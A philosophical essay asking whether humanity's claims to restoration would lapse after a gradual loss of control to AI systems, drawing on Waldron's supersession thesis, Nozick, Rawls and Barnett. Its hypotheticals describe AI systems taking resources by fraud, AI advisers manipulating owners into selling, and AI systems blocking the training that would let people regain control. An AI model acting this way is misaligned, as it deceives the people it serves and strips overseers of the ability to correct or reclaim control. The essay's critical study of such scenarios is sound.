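# Whether humanity's claims to restoration would fade after a gradual disempowerment

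## What would it mean for humanity to lose control gradually, and what might it claim back?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers to AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which a powerful AI system seizes control abruptly. They think the loss could become effectively irreversible. But if people were still able to ask for control back decades later, would they still be entitled to it?

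Political philosophers have long argued about claims of that age, mostly over land that European settlers took from Indigenous peoples. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher descended from settlers in New Zealand, argues in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004) that some of these claims can lapse. A change of circumstances can make a situation that began in injustice no longer unjust. The duty to return what was taken then lapses, because returning it would not end a continuing injustice.

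Nobody appears to have published work applying this thesis to humanity as the dispossessed party. The application here is therefore new, and the works cited support only parts of it.

### Why institutions serve people, and how they might stop

Markets, governments and cultures broadly deliver what people want, though nothing in their design guarantees it. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of human influence. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because every large institution so far has depended on human labour and thought, so a government or industry that ruins its people eventually ruins itself. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

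The economy depends on people to work and to spend their wages, and their spending steers production. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, households stop receiving those wages, and firms produce for whatever demand is left. Managers who would rather keep people in charge may be unable to, since a company that insists on close human oversight falls behind competitors that hand decisions to faster systems.

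States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to that of "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and similar income and can listen less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits and policed its streets with automated systems could listen even less, because citizens could no longer put pressure on it by refusing to pay taxes or obey orders. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI systems to advise them, draft legislation and interpret the law.

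The cultural part of the argument is harder to state precisely. Ideas and customs have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on. This limited the damage they could do, because a community's customs disappear when it collapses. That limit weakens as AI systems produce, select and even consume a growing share of culture.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution would correct a failing one. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it has dealt with poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. This example supports the argument more strongly than the lobbying does, because it doesn't require anyone to behave badly.

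Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than today, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure necessities, for instance because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. As a cultural example of relative disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America today, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing while their place within modern states remains marginal. They draw no conclusion from this comparison about what anyone is owed.

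### How seriously to take the scenario

All of this remains hypothetical. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that many AI catastrophe scenarios rest on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise. They add that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People who hand over a task may keep the right to overrule or replace the system, along with institutions that can revise the whole arrangement.

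Some work has already moved from people to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) mentions chat applications that people use as educators and even as primary caregivers, and notes that the workers AI affects are now often highly skilled professionals. It leaves open whether corporate lay-offs are caused by AI or by something else, such as poor business decisions. These examples show that AI systems can take over tasks that people used to do for one another, but they fall far short of showing that people are losing control of the economy.

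Jedlička mainly criticises the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that they treat technology as the cause of change and society as passive. Nearly all their feedback loops speed the process up, with each loss of influence making the next one easier. He argues that real societies act on their interpretation of what is happening to them, whether or not it is accurate. His example is a bank run, in which a false belief that the bank will fail is enough to make it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, a break he calls a "social singularity".

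Jedlička also finds organised resistance missing from the account by Kulveit and colleagues. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 with demands about AI. He thinks the European Union, with its tradition of market regulation and social insurance, may absorb the shock better than the United States, and that the Chinese state may control AI more tightly. A loss that is "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, therefore looks less likely to him than one that varies from place to place. Individual psychology could strengthen or weaken resistance, since people tend to push back when they feel a machine limiting their freedom but may defend one they have grown attached to.

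Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. They expect that those who resist delegation will lose out to those who don't, that countries which hold back will become weaker than those which press on, and that AI-equipped security forces could head off revolt. Jedlička is right that they pay little attention to conflict, but his own examples support him less than he might wish, since he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also grants that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising might entrench the order it attacked. His critique is a much stronger argument against a smooth and uniform decline than against decades of lost influence.

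How people lose control would affect what they could claim afterwards. A loss that people fought at every stage would leave a very different record of consent from one that they barely noticed. If some countries kept control while others lost it, "humanity" would be an awkward name for the claimant.

### What people might ask for

People might demand three things that are easily confused. They might want resources back, meaning land, energy, machinery and the income they bring. They might want self-government, the power to decide how their societies are run and to change their minds about it. Or they might want repair for the wrong, if there was one, through an admission, an apology or compensation. Restitution is the return of the very thing that someone took. Here, restoration means restitution to humanity, whether of resources, self-government or both. Reparation means repair for the wrong,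 and it can be due whether or not anything is returned.

An argument that defeats one demand may not defeat the others. Waldron denies that titles and jurisdictions settlers took in the nineteenth century should simply revert to their original holders. Yet he accepts that people may properly demand apologies, and that the descendants may be owed at least symbolic compensation. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* makes a sharper distinction, arguing that changed circumstances may end a claim to restitution but not a claim to reparation.

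A population living comfortably on payments from AI-run industries would also have plenty of resources but little self-government. Bales draws a relevant distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He writes about takeovers, in which AI systems actively seize power, but his categories also apply to slower losses. People suffer incapacitation when they lose the power to build decent lives for themselves, which includes getting food and shelter. They suffer disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. His third category, domination, covers illegitimate power over people. Returning resources would do a good deal to reduce incapacitation but might do almost nothing about disenfranchisement.

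*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework on which humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If that is possible, people could regain self-government while AI systems kept doing most of the day-to-day work, provided that people set the goals and could enforce a change of course. That would be a much smaller demand than a return to the world before AI, and perhaps harder to refuse.

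### A valid claim and the power to enforce it

Having a right to something is different from being able to get it. If an army occupies a family's house, the family still owns it when they give up hope of returning. Similarly, being strong enough to seize a territory does not show that the territory belongs to the group that seizes it.

Most writing on disempowerment is about power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that strikes, votes and protests would stop working, and they cite economists who fear that people could become too weak to preserve their property rights. Sienicki and Sienicki go further and define disempowerment in terms of power, counting it as permanent only once humanity has lost, for good, both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. A person could accept all of this and still hold that humanity's claim to restoration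 was as good as ever.

Supersession concerns whether a claim is still valid. If people could never recover control because AI systems guarded it too well, their claim would not have been superseded, and the injustice would remain even though nobody could put it right. Likewise, being able to take control back would not settle whether people ought to do so.

A valid claim has some force if those who hold power care about justice, or if others who still have power are willing to act on it. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems would be unconcerned with human flourishing, and a valid claim would have very little force against such systems once humanity had lost control. Kulveit and colleagues don't need that assumption. In their scenario, each system may follow its instructions exactly while the whole drifts away from human interests. No one knows whether systems like these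 could be brought to honour an old claim, but the possibility gives the claim's validity practical importance.

### One hundred units

An invented example makes it easier to vary some of these things while holding others fixed. Suppose the world's land, energy, machinery and computing power are divided into 100 identical units, and people control all of them at the start. Forty years later, AI systems control 90 units and people control 10. Controlling a unit means deciding how it is used, regardless of who legally owns it.

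At an even pace, 2.25 units would change hands each year. People would lose their majority in the twenty-third year, quite possibly without anyone noticing at the time. They might not be poorer. If each unit yielded twenty times as much as before, the 10 that people kept would bring in twice what their 100 once did, which is an extreme form of relative disempowerment. If yields stayed flat and the price of food and energy rose, the same 10 units might not keep everyone alive.

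The transfer could have come about in three ways:

- In version A, AI systems gained the 90 units by fraud or force.
- In version B, people and firms sold their units or delegated control of them voluntarily, under competitive pressure. Each seller had reason to think that holding out would mean going under.
- In version C, the units passed to AI systems through laws. Legislatures and courts followed their own procedures, but these institutions no longer depended on people for revenue, labour or obedience.

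Version A is the closest to the land seizures Waldron had in mind and to takeover in Bales's sense, although here the seizure is spread over forty years. It is a borderline case of gradual disempowerment, if it is one at all, but it is included because few would dispute that it begins with a wrong. Versions B and C follow the economic and political parts of the account in Kulveit and colleagues. A real case would probably combine the two, with profits from the voluntary sales in B paying for the lobbying that produces the laws in C.

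The figures measure only resources. People with 10 units might still have a parliament that decides things, or they might have no say in anything. The answer about self-government may differ between these cases even if the answer about resources is the same. The example also doesn't specify whether the AI systems have needs or interests that justice should count.

All three versions end with the same 90 to 10 division. If justice depended only on who needs what in year forty, we would have to treat all three alike. So if people are owed more in version A than in version B, the reason must be how the units changed hands. Supersession applies only if there was an injustice to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues expressly decline to argue about whether the systems they describe are just, so their account alone doesn't settle whether the people in versions B and C have suffered a wrong or only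 a loss.

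## How can an injustice stop being one without being put right?

In version A of the example, AI systems gain 90 of the world's 100 units by fraud or force. Suppose nobody returns anything or apologises, and the systems still hold all 90 in year forty. Waldron would say that we can't tell whether the injustice has lasted forty years until we know what else happened in that time, though most people would say that it has.

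Jeremy Waldron made the argument in a 1992 paper, *Superseding Historic Injustice*, and returned to it in 2004. The philosopher David Lyons anticipated it in a 1977 essay on American Indian land claims, where he questioned whether original rights to land survive regardless of what happens afterwards.

### The argument in steps

Waldron doesn't number his premises, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

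1. Whether a group may hold a resource and keep others away from it depends partly on circumstances, such as how scarce the resource is and who else needs it.
2. If circumstances affect what counts as a just acquisition, they also affect what counts as an unjust intrusion on someone else's holding.
3. If they affect what counts as an unjust intrusion, they also affect whether an intrusion that has already happened remains unjust as it goes on.
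4. After a wrongful taking, circumstances sometimes change in ways that matter to justice.
5. So a situation that someone created unjustly may later become one that justice allows, or even requires, although nobody has put the original wrong right.
6. Returning a holding in order to end a continuing injustice makes sense only while the injustice continues. Once it stops, the duty to return lapses.

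The original act remains just as wrong, but the situation it led to can stop being unjust. Waldron insists that this is different from changing the remedy. If a court awards money because handing back a house has become impractical, the occupation of the house is still unjust. After supersession, there is no continuing injustice for a return to correct, though the victims may still have a claim to compensation for the original wrong.

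Sanderson's *Against Supersession* (2011) lists this argument alongside two others of Waldron's that are easy to confuse with it. One is that nobody can verify how the victims would have fared without the injustice, so nobody knows what would restore them to that position. The other is that entitlements fade over time. The six steps rely on neither, so they could apply even if everyone knew exactly what the victims had lost and the victims missed it as much as they did on the first day.

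### Three droughts

Waldron's main illustration is a dry plain where several groups live, each with its own waterhole. There is enough water for everyone, so group G can use its waterhole without asking permission and can tell group F to drink at its own. Then one year every waterhole in the east of the plain dries up except G's. Waldron thinks G no longer has the right to turn F away. G may have to ration the water among everyone in the east, and its own members may lose the freedom to drink as they please. The example supports the premise that even when nobody has done anything wrong, a valid title can shrink if other people's need becomes great enough.

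Suppose instead that the wrong comes before the drought. While water is still plentiful, F's members greedily use violence to make G share its waterhole, while keeping their own to themselves. This is plainly unjust. Later the drought comes and F's waterhole dries up. If F's members had stayed at home, G would now have to let them in. Since they would be entitled to use the water anyway, their use of it is no longer an injustice. Anyone who denies this must say that F's members should go thirsty because they arrived by force last year, even though they could rightfully have drunk if they had arrived this morning.

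In the versions so far, F's need came only from the bad luck of the drought, but in Waldron's last version the injustice contributes to it too. From their old home, F's members could have walked to other waterholes in the west. By settling beside G's, they put those out of reach, so when the drought comes they have nowhere else to go. Waldron is prepared to concede that this makes the raiders less deserving, but he then asks about their infant children, who took no part in the raid and many of whom would die on the trek west. The children are at G's waterhole only because of an injustice, yet G must still share with them. A wrong can therefore help to create the circumstances that later make its result acceptable.

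This is the most uncomfortable of the three cases, and the one Waldron needs most for real settlements, where settlers' descendants live where they do because of what their ancestors did. But it supports a fairly modest claim, since the children gain only a share of the water and G's members go on drinking throughout. In version A the AI systems hold nine tenths of everything, and needing some of it would not justify a share that large.

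*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* retells the story with explorers stranded on a small planet and makes the stakes explicit. After a disaster, two groups live off resources that barely keep both alive, so any transfer back to the original owners would threaten the newcomers' lives. It is hard to object to letting the newcomers stay in that case, but much less obvious what to say if a transfer would only make them poorer.

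### Why waiting is not enough

The drought could arrive a week after the raid or a century after it. If it never came, F's intrusion would be as unjust in its hundredth year as in its first. Waldron says the passage of time establishes nothing by itself, and that he knows of no argument that relies on time alone. When long possession seems to strengthen a title, it is because people have formed expectations, evidence of the original title has gone missing, or the owner has failed to police the property. Adverse possession, the legal rule that can turn a long-term occupier into an owner, comes closest to an exception. But its defenders mostly appeal to the same sorts of reasons, and the political scientist Burke Hendrix suggests it arguably rests on consent, since the owner has abandoned the property.

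The forty years in the 100-unit example therefore do not by themselves determine whether humanity still has a claim. If AI systems took 90 units by fraud and nothing else relevant changed, humanity's claim would be as strong after four hundred years as it was in the first.

Waldron names three kinds of change that might be relevant, though he admits the list is incomplete. Population, economic life or geography may change, which alters who needs what. People may become attached to what they hold, or lose their attachment to what they once held. The balance of forces may also shift, which matters if property conventions grow out of what each side can defend. The waterhole cases depend on changes in need. Need is also prominent in his account of New Zealand, where the population is about twenty times what it was in 1840 and the descendants of settlers have no other country that would take them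 all.

None of these changes is bound to happen. Waldron's test case in 2004 was the Israeli settlements in the Occupied Territories, whose establishment he took to be unjust. The settlers lived within a day's walk of a state where they had a right to live, so they were not stranded as the New Zealanders were. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible in certain limited circumstances, and that it isn't clear whether the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions.

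Change can also make an injustice worse. Suppose that after the raid G's waterhole starts to fail while F's own stays full. G now needs its water more, and F needs it no more than before, so the same intrusion does greater harm. Similarly, if people's 10 units stopped being enough to live on, the AI systems' 90 units would be harder to justify in year forty than in year ten. A slide from relative into absolute disempowerment would strengthen humanity's claim to resources, at least insofar as that claim rests on need.

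Waldron (1992) attaches two conditions to the argument. It applies only if people are making an honest attempt to arrange things justly for the future, and it overrides only repairs that would lead away from that just arrangement, so any repair compatible with it can go ahead. The first condition is important here because the AI systems Bales imagines, which are unconcerned with human flourishing, would be making no such attempt. They could not justify keeping their 90 units by pointing to needs the units might serve under a fairer arrangement they had no intention of introducing.

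Someone also has to decide which changes count. "Everything depends on which circumstances are taken to be morally significant," Waldron wrote in 1992. The legal scholar Gordon Christie quotes this line in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*. He objects that theorists decide what counts as property, and what counts as a relevant change, by the standards of one legal and moral tradition, and leave out Indigenous understandings of the ties between people and land. Christie does not set out to refute the logic of supersession, and his objection leaves the waterhole cases more or less intact, but it has more force against confident verdicts about actual land. People could make much the same objection if AI systems drew up the theory of justice used to decide whether humanity's claims had lapsed.

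### How much of a claim can lapse

Waldron offers both an argument and an outlook, and one can accept either without the other. The argument is that changed circumstances can make an unjust situation just. The outlook, which he calls the "spirit" of the thesis, is that people who cannot avoid living side by side should share the resources around them as though they were a new community, even if some are there because of a wrong. On this view, justice is mainly about the people and resources that exist now.

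The political philosophers Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore separate the two, pointing out that the bare thesis requires only that claims based on the past give way at some point. Someone could hold that historical claims are very strong, that they give way only to a need like thirst, and that they regain their force as soon as it has passed. That person would agree with Waldron about all three droughts but might still disagree with him about New Zealand.

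Meyer and Waligore also distinguish partial, dormant and final supersession. Supersession is partial when some of the old claim remains, for instance when G's history at the waterhole still affects the terms on which F may share it. It is dormant when the claim is suspended only while the circumstances last, so that F would have to leave if a new waterhole appeared. It is final when the claim ends for good, perhaps because both groups have become so attached to the place over generations that expelling anyone would be wrong. Waldron's own text allows for the dormant form, since he says in the case of the stranded children that G must share at least until F's members can practicably move elsewhere.

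Suppose that in year forty, 60 of the 90 units run the power grids, water supply and farms on which nearly everyone depends, and no human knows how to operate them. Handing over all 90 at once would kill many people, including some who never asked for the handover, but the other 30 could change hands safely. Humanity's claim would then be partly superseded. People could have those 30 units back immediately, bringing their total to 40, but not the remaining 60. If training enough engineers took ten years, the claim to those 60 would be dormant until year fifty, when people could have them back too. The supersession would be final only if something permanently ruled out their return.

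The result in this example depends on whether anyone trains the engineers, but not on whether AI systems have interests that count, because every life at risk is human. AI systems that prevented the training would be preserving the circumstance that suspended humanity's claim. Waldron's stranding case suggests that the endangered lives would still have to count, whoever was to blame for the danger. But preventing the training would be a new wrong, and nothing in his argument excuses it.

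In *Supersession*, his 2022 reply to critics, Waldron accepts that supersession is a matter of degree, a point he credits to Meyer and Waligore. He places the waterholes example at one end of a spectrum. He says that whether any supersession has occurred can still be a yes-or-no question, even though its extent is not. This concession is significant because the earlier papers could easily leave a reader thinking that a claim to return either survives whole or lapses entirely. But he doesn't concede that part of the claim must always survive. He rejects the idea that newcomers whose need is great enough must always accept weaker rights because of the earlier wrong, or because others owned the place first.

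That disagreement partly reflects two ways of describing what happens to the old claim. An outweighed claim usually leaves a debt. Someone who breaks a stranger's window to escape a fire does nothing wrong, but should probably pay for the glass. Similarly, F may owe something for the water it drinks during the drought if G's claim is merely outweighed. But if F's drinking is what justice requires, as Waldron maintains, F owes nothing for that water, though it may still owe something for the raid. The waterhole cases don't settle which description is right, because F's members get the water under both.

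### Could a strict historical theory refuse?

Robert Nozick is the philosopher most likely to resist all this. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a historical entitlement theory of justice, in which whether a holding is just depends on how it came about. A principle of acquisition governs how people come to own things that nobody owned before, and a principle of transfer governs how things pass between owners, for example by sale or gift. A principle of rectification governs what should happen when someone breaks either of these. Nozick contrasted this theory with those that judge a distribution by its pattern, such as how equal it is or how well it matches people's needs.

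At first sight, this leaves no room for supersession. F's raid broke the rule on transfer, so rectification requires that G get its exclusive waterhole back, and the drought is irrelevant because it is not part of the history of G's title.

But Nozick also uses a waterhole example, to illustrate a limit on ownership that he calls the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. An owner may not use property in a way that makes others worse off than, roughly, they would be if it had stayed open to everyone. So nobody may appropriate the only waterhole in a desert and "charge what he will". The same applies to an owner whose waterhole was once one of many, if all the others happen to dry up. Nozick says that every title carries the "historical shadow" of this proviso, so the limit was there from the beginning but had no effect while water was plentiful. In the abstract of a 2005 article, listed on PhilArchive,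 Waldron goes further and suggests that Nozick's theory can be read as one in which rights to well-being come first and property has to fit around them.

Nozick and Waldron largely agree, then, about the innocent drought. Waldron says that nobody can deny the possibility of supersession without making historical entitlement "utterly impervious" to circumstances. This is slightly too strong, because a stricter theorist could consistently hold that circumstances matter only when a person first acquires a thing. Scarcity might then prevent a new claim to a waterhole but could not disturb an old one. This position blocks the step from unjust intrusions to continuing ones, but it also allows G to let its neighbours die beside a full waterhole, which Nozick himself was unwilling to accept.

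A more attractive objection is that need limits an innocent owner's rights, but wrongdoers can't benefit from that limit. This rules out the raiders' claim, but not their children's, unless guilt is inherited. It would also be hard to apply to AI systems, since a system copied and retrained many times over forty years may not clearly be either the original taker or its innocent offspring.

A historical theorist does better to accept that supersession is possible and dispute how far it goes. Need may justify using a thing without justifying ownership of it. Nozick forbids the owner of the last waterhole to charge whatever he likes, but this doesn't rule out charging something. Julio Montero, one of the critics Waldron replied to in 2022, similarly argues that F may become entitled to use G's waterhole without coming to own it, and may have to compensate G or move away once it can meet its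 needs elsewhere.

The historical theorist can also hold that circumstances must change a great deal before an injustice is superseded. Nozick's baseline is low enough that a population could grow twentyfold without anyone falling below it, provided that the land also became more productive. Under a theory of equal shares, redistribution would be required much sooner, since population growth alone changes the size of an equal share. How much supersession there is in the world therefore depends heavily on which theory of justice is correct. We cannot settle that with the waterhole cases, because under almost every theory people dying of thirst should get water.

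Claims to rectification survive as well. Waldron notes that these claims, in Nozick's theory, don't assume that the injustice is continuing, whereas supersession concerns only continuing injustice. Nozick also did not want his theory to protect holdings that stem from injustice. In a passage that Waldron cites in his reply, Nozick warned that nobody could use the theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments unless it was clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme.

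In version A, a follower of Nozick would say that the 90 units still belong to people, except to the extent that returning them would push someone below the baseline. In version B, every sale was voluntary, so the history contains no obvious breach to rectify. Yet the proviso also prohibits transfers into an "agglomeration" that leaves others below the baseline. If the 10 units that people kept could no longer feed them, even this theory would strictly limit what the AI systems could do with the other 90.

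## Would a gradual loss of control wrong anyone?

A claim to restoration can be superseded only if there was an injustice to begin with. A man who sold his house thirty years ago can't demand it back just because he regrets the sale, since the buyer's possession was never unjust. Likewise, if people lost control to AI systems fairly, they would never have had a claim to restoration that could fade.

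Version A of the 100-unit example meets this condition, since taking 90 units by fraud or force is wrong on almost any view. The sales under competitive pressure in version B and the transfers by law in version C are harder to judge.

### Barnett's defence of peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks humanity could lose control without anyone doing wrong. He condemns seizures of power by force, but if people hand power over through legal and economic processes, he expects the result to be good, or at least morally neutral.

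Barnett's main comparison is with the aristocracy, and he made it in January 2025 in comments on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Landowning families lost much of their influence during the industrial revolution, and few people now think this was bad. He gives two reasons. The economy was growing, so individual aristocrats could prosper while their class declined, and many did by investing in industry. The interests of everyone else, who mostly gained, also counted. He thinks people could similarly grow richer by trading with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. AI systems might also deserve the freedom to pursue their own aims, as children do when they grow up.

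Elsewhere he imagines silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do. If they lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, he sees no more reason to object than if a group of humans had done so.

The comparison with the aristocracy shows that having a smaller share of power is not in itself an injury, but it is less useful for deciding whether people would keep a right to govern themselves. Aristocrats ruled over people who had just as much right to a say, so some of what they lost was never rightfully theirs. Human control of AI systems would resemble aristocratic rule only if the interests of AI systems count in their own right. Barnett stipulates that the robots in his example have such interests, but nobody knows whether real systems will.

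In countries that became democracies, former aristocrats also generally became citizens like everyone else. The equivalent for humanity would be an economy run mostly by AI systems in which people still had a full political voice. If people held 10 units and had no say in anything, they would have lost far more than the aristocrats did.

### Just steps from a just start

A simple argument about entitlement supports Barnett's view. Suppose people justly control all 100 units, and one owner sells a unit to an AI system at an agreed price, without deceit on either side. Nobody seems to have a complaint, so the new division of 99 to 1 is just. The same is true of each later sale, so after ninety sales the division is 10 to 90 and no injustice has occurred. Nozick's theory treats transfers in general this way, subject to the limits of his proviso.

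The starting point is open to doubt, because much of the land in those 100 units was taken by conquest at some time, and selling land doesn't fix a bad title. But this objection would mostly help the people whose land was taken. An AI system that had bought stolen land might owe it to an Indigenous people, and would hardly owe it to the settlers' descendants who sold it. So the objection shows that some of the sales were defective without giving humanity as a whole a claim.

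It makes more sense to challenge the individual sales, but competitive pressure isn't normally grounds for cancelling a contract. A shopkeeper who sells up because a supermarket has taken her customers can't reclaim the shop, although she could if the buyer had threatened to burn it down. In version B, unusually, the sellers put much of the pressure on one another. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year if no firm delegates its decisions to AI systems, 12 if it alone delegates, 4 if it alone refuses, and 6 if they all delegate. Each firm earns more by delegating, whatever the others do. So they all delegate and earn 6 instead of 10, an outcome none of them agreed to, even though each agreed to its own contract.

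This pressure could build before any AI system competes with people on its own behalf. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. People outside these teams would then have fewer ways to influence what the economy produces.

None of this gives a seller much of a case against the buyer, who threatened nobody. The firms needed a rule that bound all of them, so their complaint is against whoever could have made such a rule and didn't. That complaint is a reason to change the rules, but only a weak reason to reverse the sales.

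The case for reversing the sales is stronger if the sellers relied on AI systems for advice. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing human-like AI, describes how a system can steer its users through warmth, framing and gentle repetition, or gradually take over their decisions. Each act of delegation is small, but together they transfer agency to the system. The paper concludes that "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy, and that disclosure alone can't solve the problem. A salesman's charm doesn't usually invalidate a sale, so this conclusion is too broad if taken literally. But a seller can often escape a contract if his trusted adviser was secretly working for the buyer. If AI advisers persuaded owners to sell to other AI systems in which the advisers had a stake, those sales would belong with the frauds in version A.

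### People who never agreed

A sale also affects people who had no part in it. Barnett grants that "only a small number of people are" deciding whether to develop AI. He compares this to our ancestors' decision to adopt agriculture, which they made with less insight than we have and which he thinks was good overall.

The comparison with agriculture is less comfortable than the one with the aristocracy. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett accepts that wars, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures. Someone can be glad that farming spread and still think that its spread involved terrible wrongs. Most of the people who were glad of the change were also not the people it harmed. Even if agriculture shows that a transition can be worth having, it doesn't show that one can happen without wronging anyone.

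Barnett gives a more general answer in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), where he favours a presumption of liberty. He doesn't think caution should be the default, because holding back innovation usually requires coercion. He allows exceptions, and would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a decade's delay to cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people might die whom faster medical progress could have saved. He weighs deaths and cures in these calculations, but not the loss of self-government.

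His presumption works fairly well for resources. A worker has no veto when her employer buys a machine, and a child has no claim to a farm that his parents sold at a fair price before he was born. Political power is different because parents can't sell their children's votes. If every generation is entitled to a say in how it is governed, no contract signed in year ten could give away the say of someone born in year twenty. So even if the transfers of resources in Version B wronged no one, Version B could still wrong the young if they lost their self-government along with the resources.

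### How fair trades can add up to an unfair position

In *Political Liberalism*, the political philosopher John Rawls argues that fair steps can lead to an unfair result. He holds that agreements are fair only if background conditions are fair, and that many separate agreements can gradually erode those conditions even if nobody cheats. Individuals can't be expected to prevent this, because none of them can see the combined effect of all their dealings. Rawls therefore proposes a division of labour in which people follow fairly simple rules in their own affairs, while taxation, inheritance law and other institutions keep correcting the background conditions.

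In the 100-unit example, someone who sells in year two lives in a world where people still hold more than 95 units. If she dislikes the terms, she can look for another buyer or keep her unit and live off it. By the end of year thirty-eight, people hold fewer than 15 units, and a seller may need the money for food and find that every possible buyer is an AI system. Even if the two contracts were identical, only the earlier one might be fair, so the entitlement argument is mistaken in treating the ninetieth sale as just like the first.

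The institutions that should correct the situation may be deteriorating too. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. A tax on large holdings can restore a fair background only while some legislature is willing to levy it, and if people wait too long, they may no longer have such a legislature.

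Rawls's argument wouldn't undo the ninety sales, however. It would require institutions that give everyone a fair share from now on, which might mean moving many units, perhaps more than half, back to people. But people would get them because justice requires it in year forty, and they would be entitled to just as many if humanity had never held any.

### Lawful purchases that leave people hungry

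Someone asked Barnett about AI systems that legally bought up farmland for other uses until large numbers of people could no longer provide for themselves. He replied that mass destitution and death would be bad whether humans or AI systems caused them, but he didn't expect them to happen, because he expected automation to create so much wealth that feeding everyone would be easy. He said people could live on dividends, sales of assets, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives, and jobs in which customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

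Another commenter, Ian Turner, doubted this in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He asked what people would have left to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would have their property, much as retired people live on savings rather than wages. Turner replied that AI systems would presumably manage capital better than people, and so might eventually own all of it.

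Both could be right. Suppose people start with 90% of the world's wealth and earn 3% a year on it, while AI systems start with 10% and earn 8%, and everyone reinvests everything. After sixty years, people have nearly six times as much as they began with, but their share has fallen to about 34%. Nobody has cheated or sold anything under pressure. But the supply of farmland doesn't grow like other wealth. If AI systems want the land and can outbid people for it, food prices could rise faster than people's wealth.

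Barnett also relies on the law, pointing out that any individual is far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of robbery or murder. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. His question points to a gap in the argument. Laws against murder protect weak individuals partly because nearly everyone else needs the same protection. AI systems might need property law among themselves, but they could exclude people from it without putting their own property at risk.

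If the purchases did leave people hungry, those people would be wronged even on Nozick's theory, because of his proviso. But this establishes only a claim to enough land or food to live on, and meeting that claim might take far fewer than 90 units.

### Lawful but not voluntary

People may not have agreed to the transfer in version C, even though it was peaceful and legal. A trustee who gives the estate to a stranger wrongs the beneficiaries even if he fills in every form correctly, because he held the power to dispose of it on their behalf. Legislatures likewise act for the people they represent. If they no longer depended on those people, their following procedure would be poor evidence that anyone had consented.

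Barnett would probably accept part of this. He says a transition would not count as peaceful if AI systems completely subverted legal and political processes so that humans lost all their rights. Version C need not go that far, since people could keep the right to own property, to sue and even to vote in elections that changed nothing. But it still looks more like a taking than a sale. Unlike the sellers in version B, people whose units were transferred by law could say they never gave them up, which gives them a claim to get those units back.

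### Who would have done the wrong?

Even version A has an obvious culprit only if AI systems can be responsible for what they do, and philosophers disagree about whether they can. But a duty to give something back doesn't always depend on blame. If a bank pays a stranger's salary into your account by mistake, you have done nothing wrong, but you can't keep the money. Likewise, an AI system that can't be blamed could still hold units that don't belong to it.

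Developers are easier to blame, since they are people and choose what to build. They might say they could not have known. *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, discusses a similar defence for early emitters of greenhouse gases, who harmed people living in the Global South today. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change appeared only in 1990, and those who emitted before then could arguably be excused for not knowing about the damage. AI developers would find it harder to plead ignorance, because researchers published warnings about gradual disempowerment in advance. They could still say that the forecasts were disputed and that any one company's restraint would have changed very little.

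Governments may be the best candidates for blame. In version C they passed the laws, and in version B they failed to make the rule that the competing firms needed. They too can say they were under pressure, since a country that restrains its own firms may fall behind others. But early in the process they still depended on their citizens and had the power to tax, regulate and negotiate with one another. A government that ignored the problem then would have a much weaker excuse than a firm about to go bankrupt.

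Some of the people who lost control would also have helped cause the loss. In version B, the owner of a firm may have sold it for a good price while her employees, who sold nothing, lost their jobs and bargaining power. If there was a wrong here, some people did it to others, and AI systems merely ended up with the units. The employees would then have at least as strong a claim against the owner as against the systems. This is another reason to be wary of treating "humanity" as a single victim.

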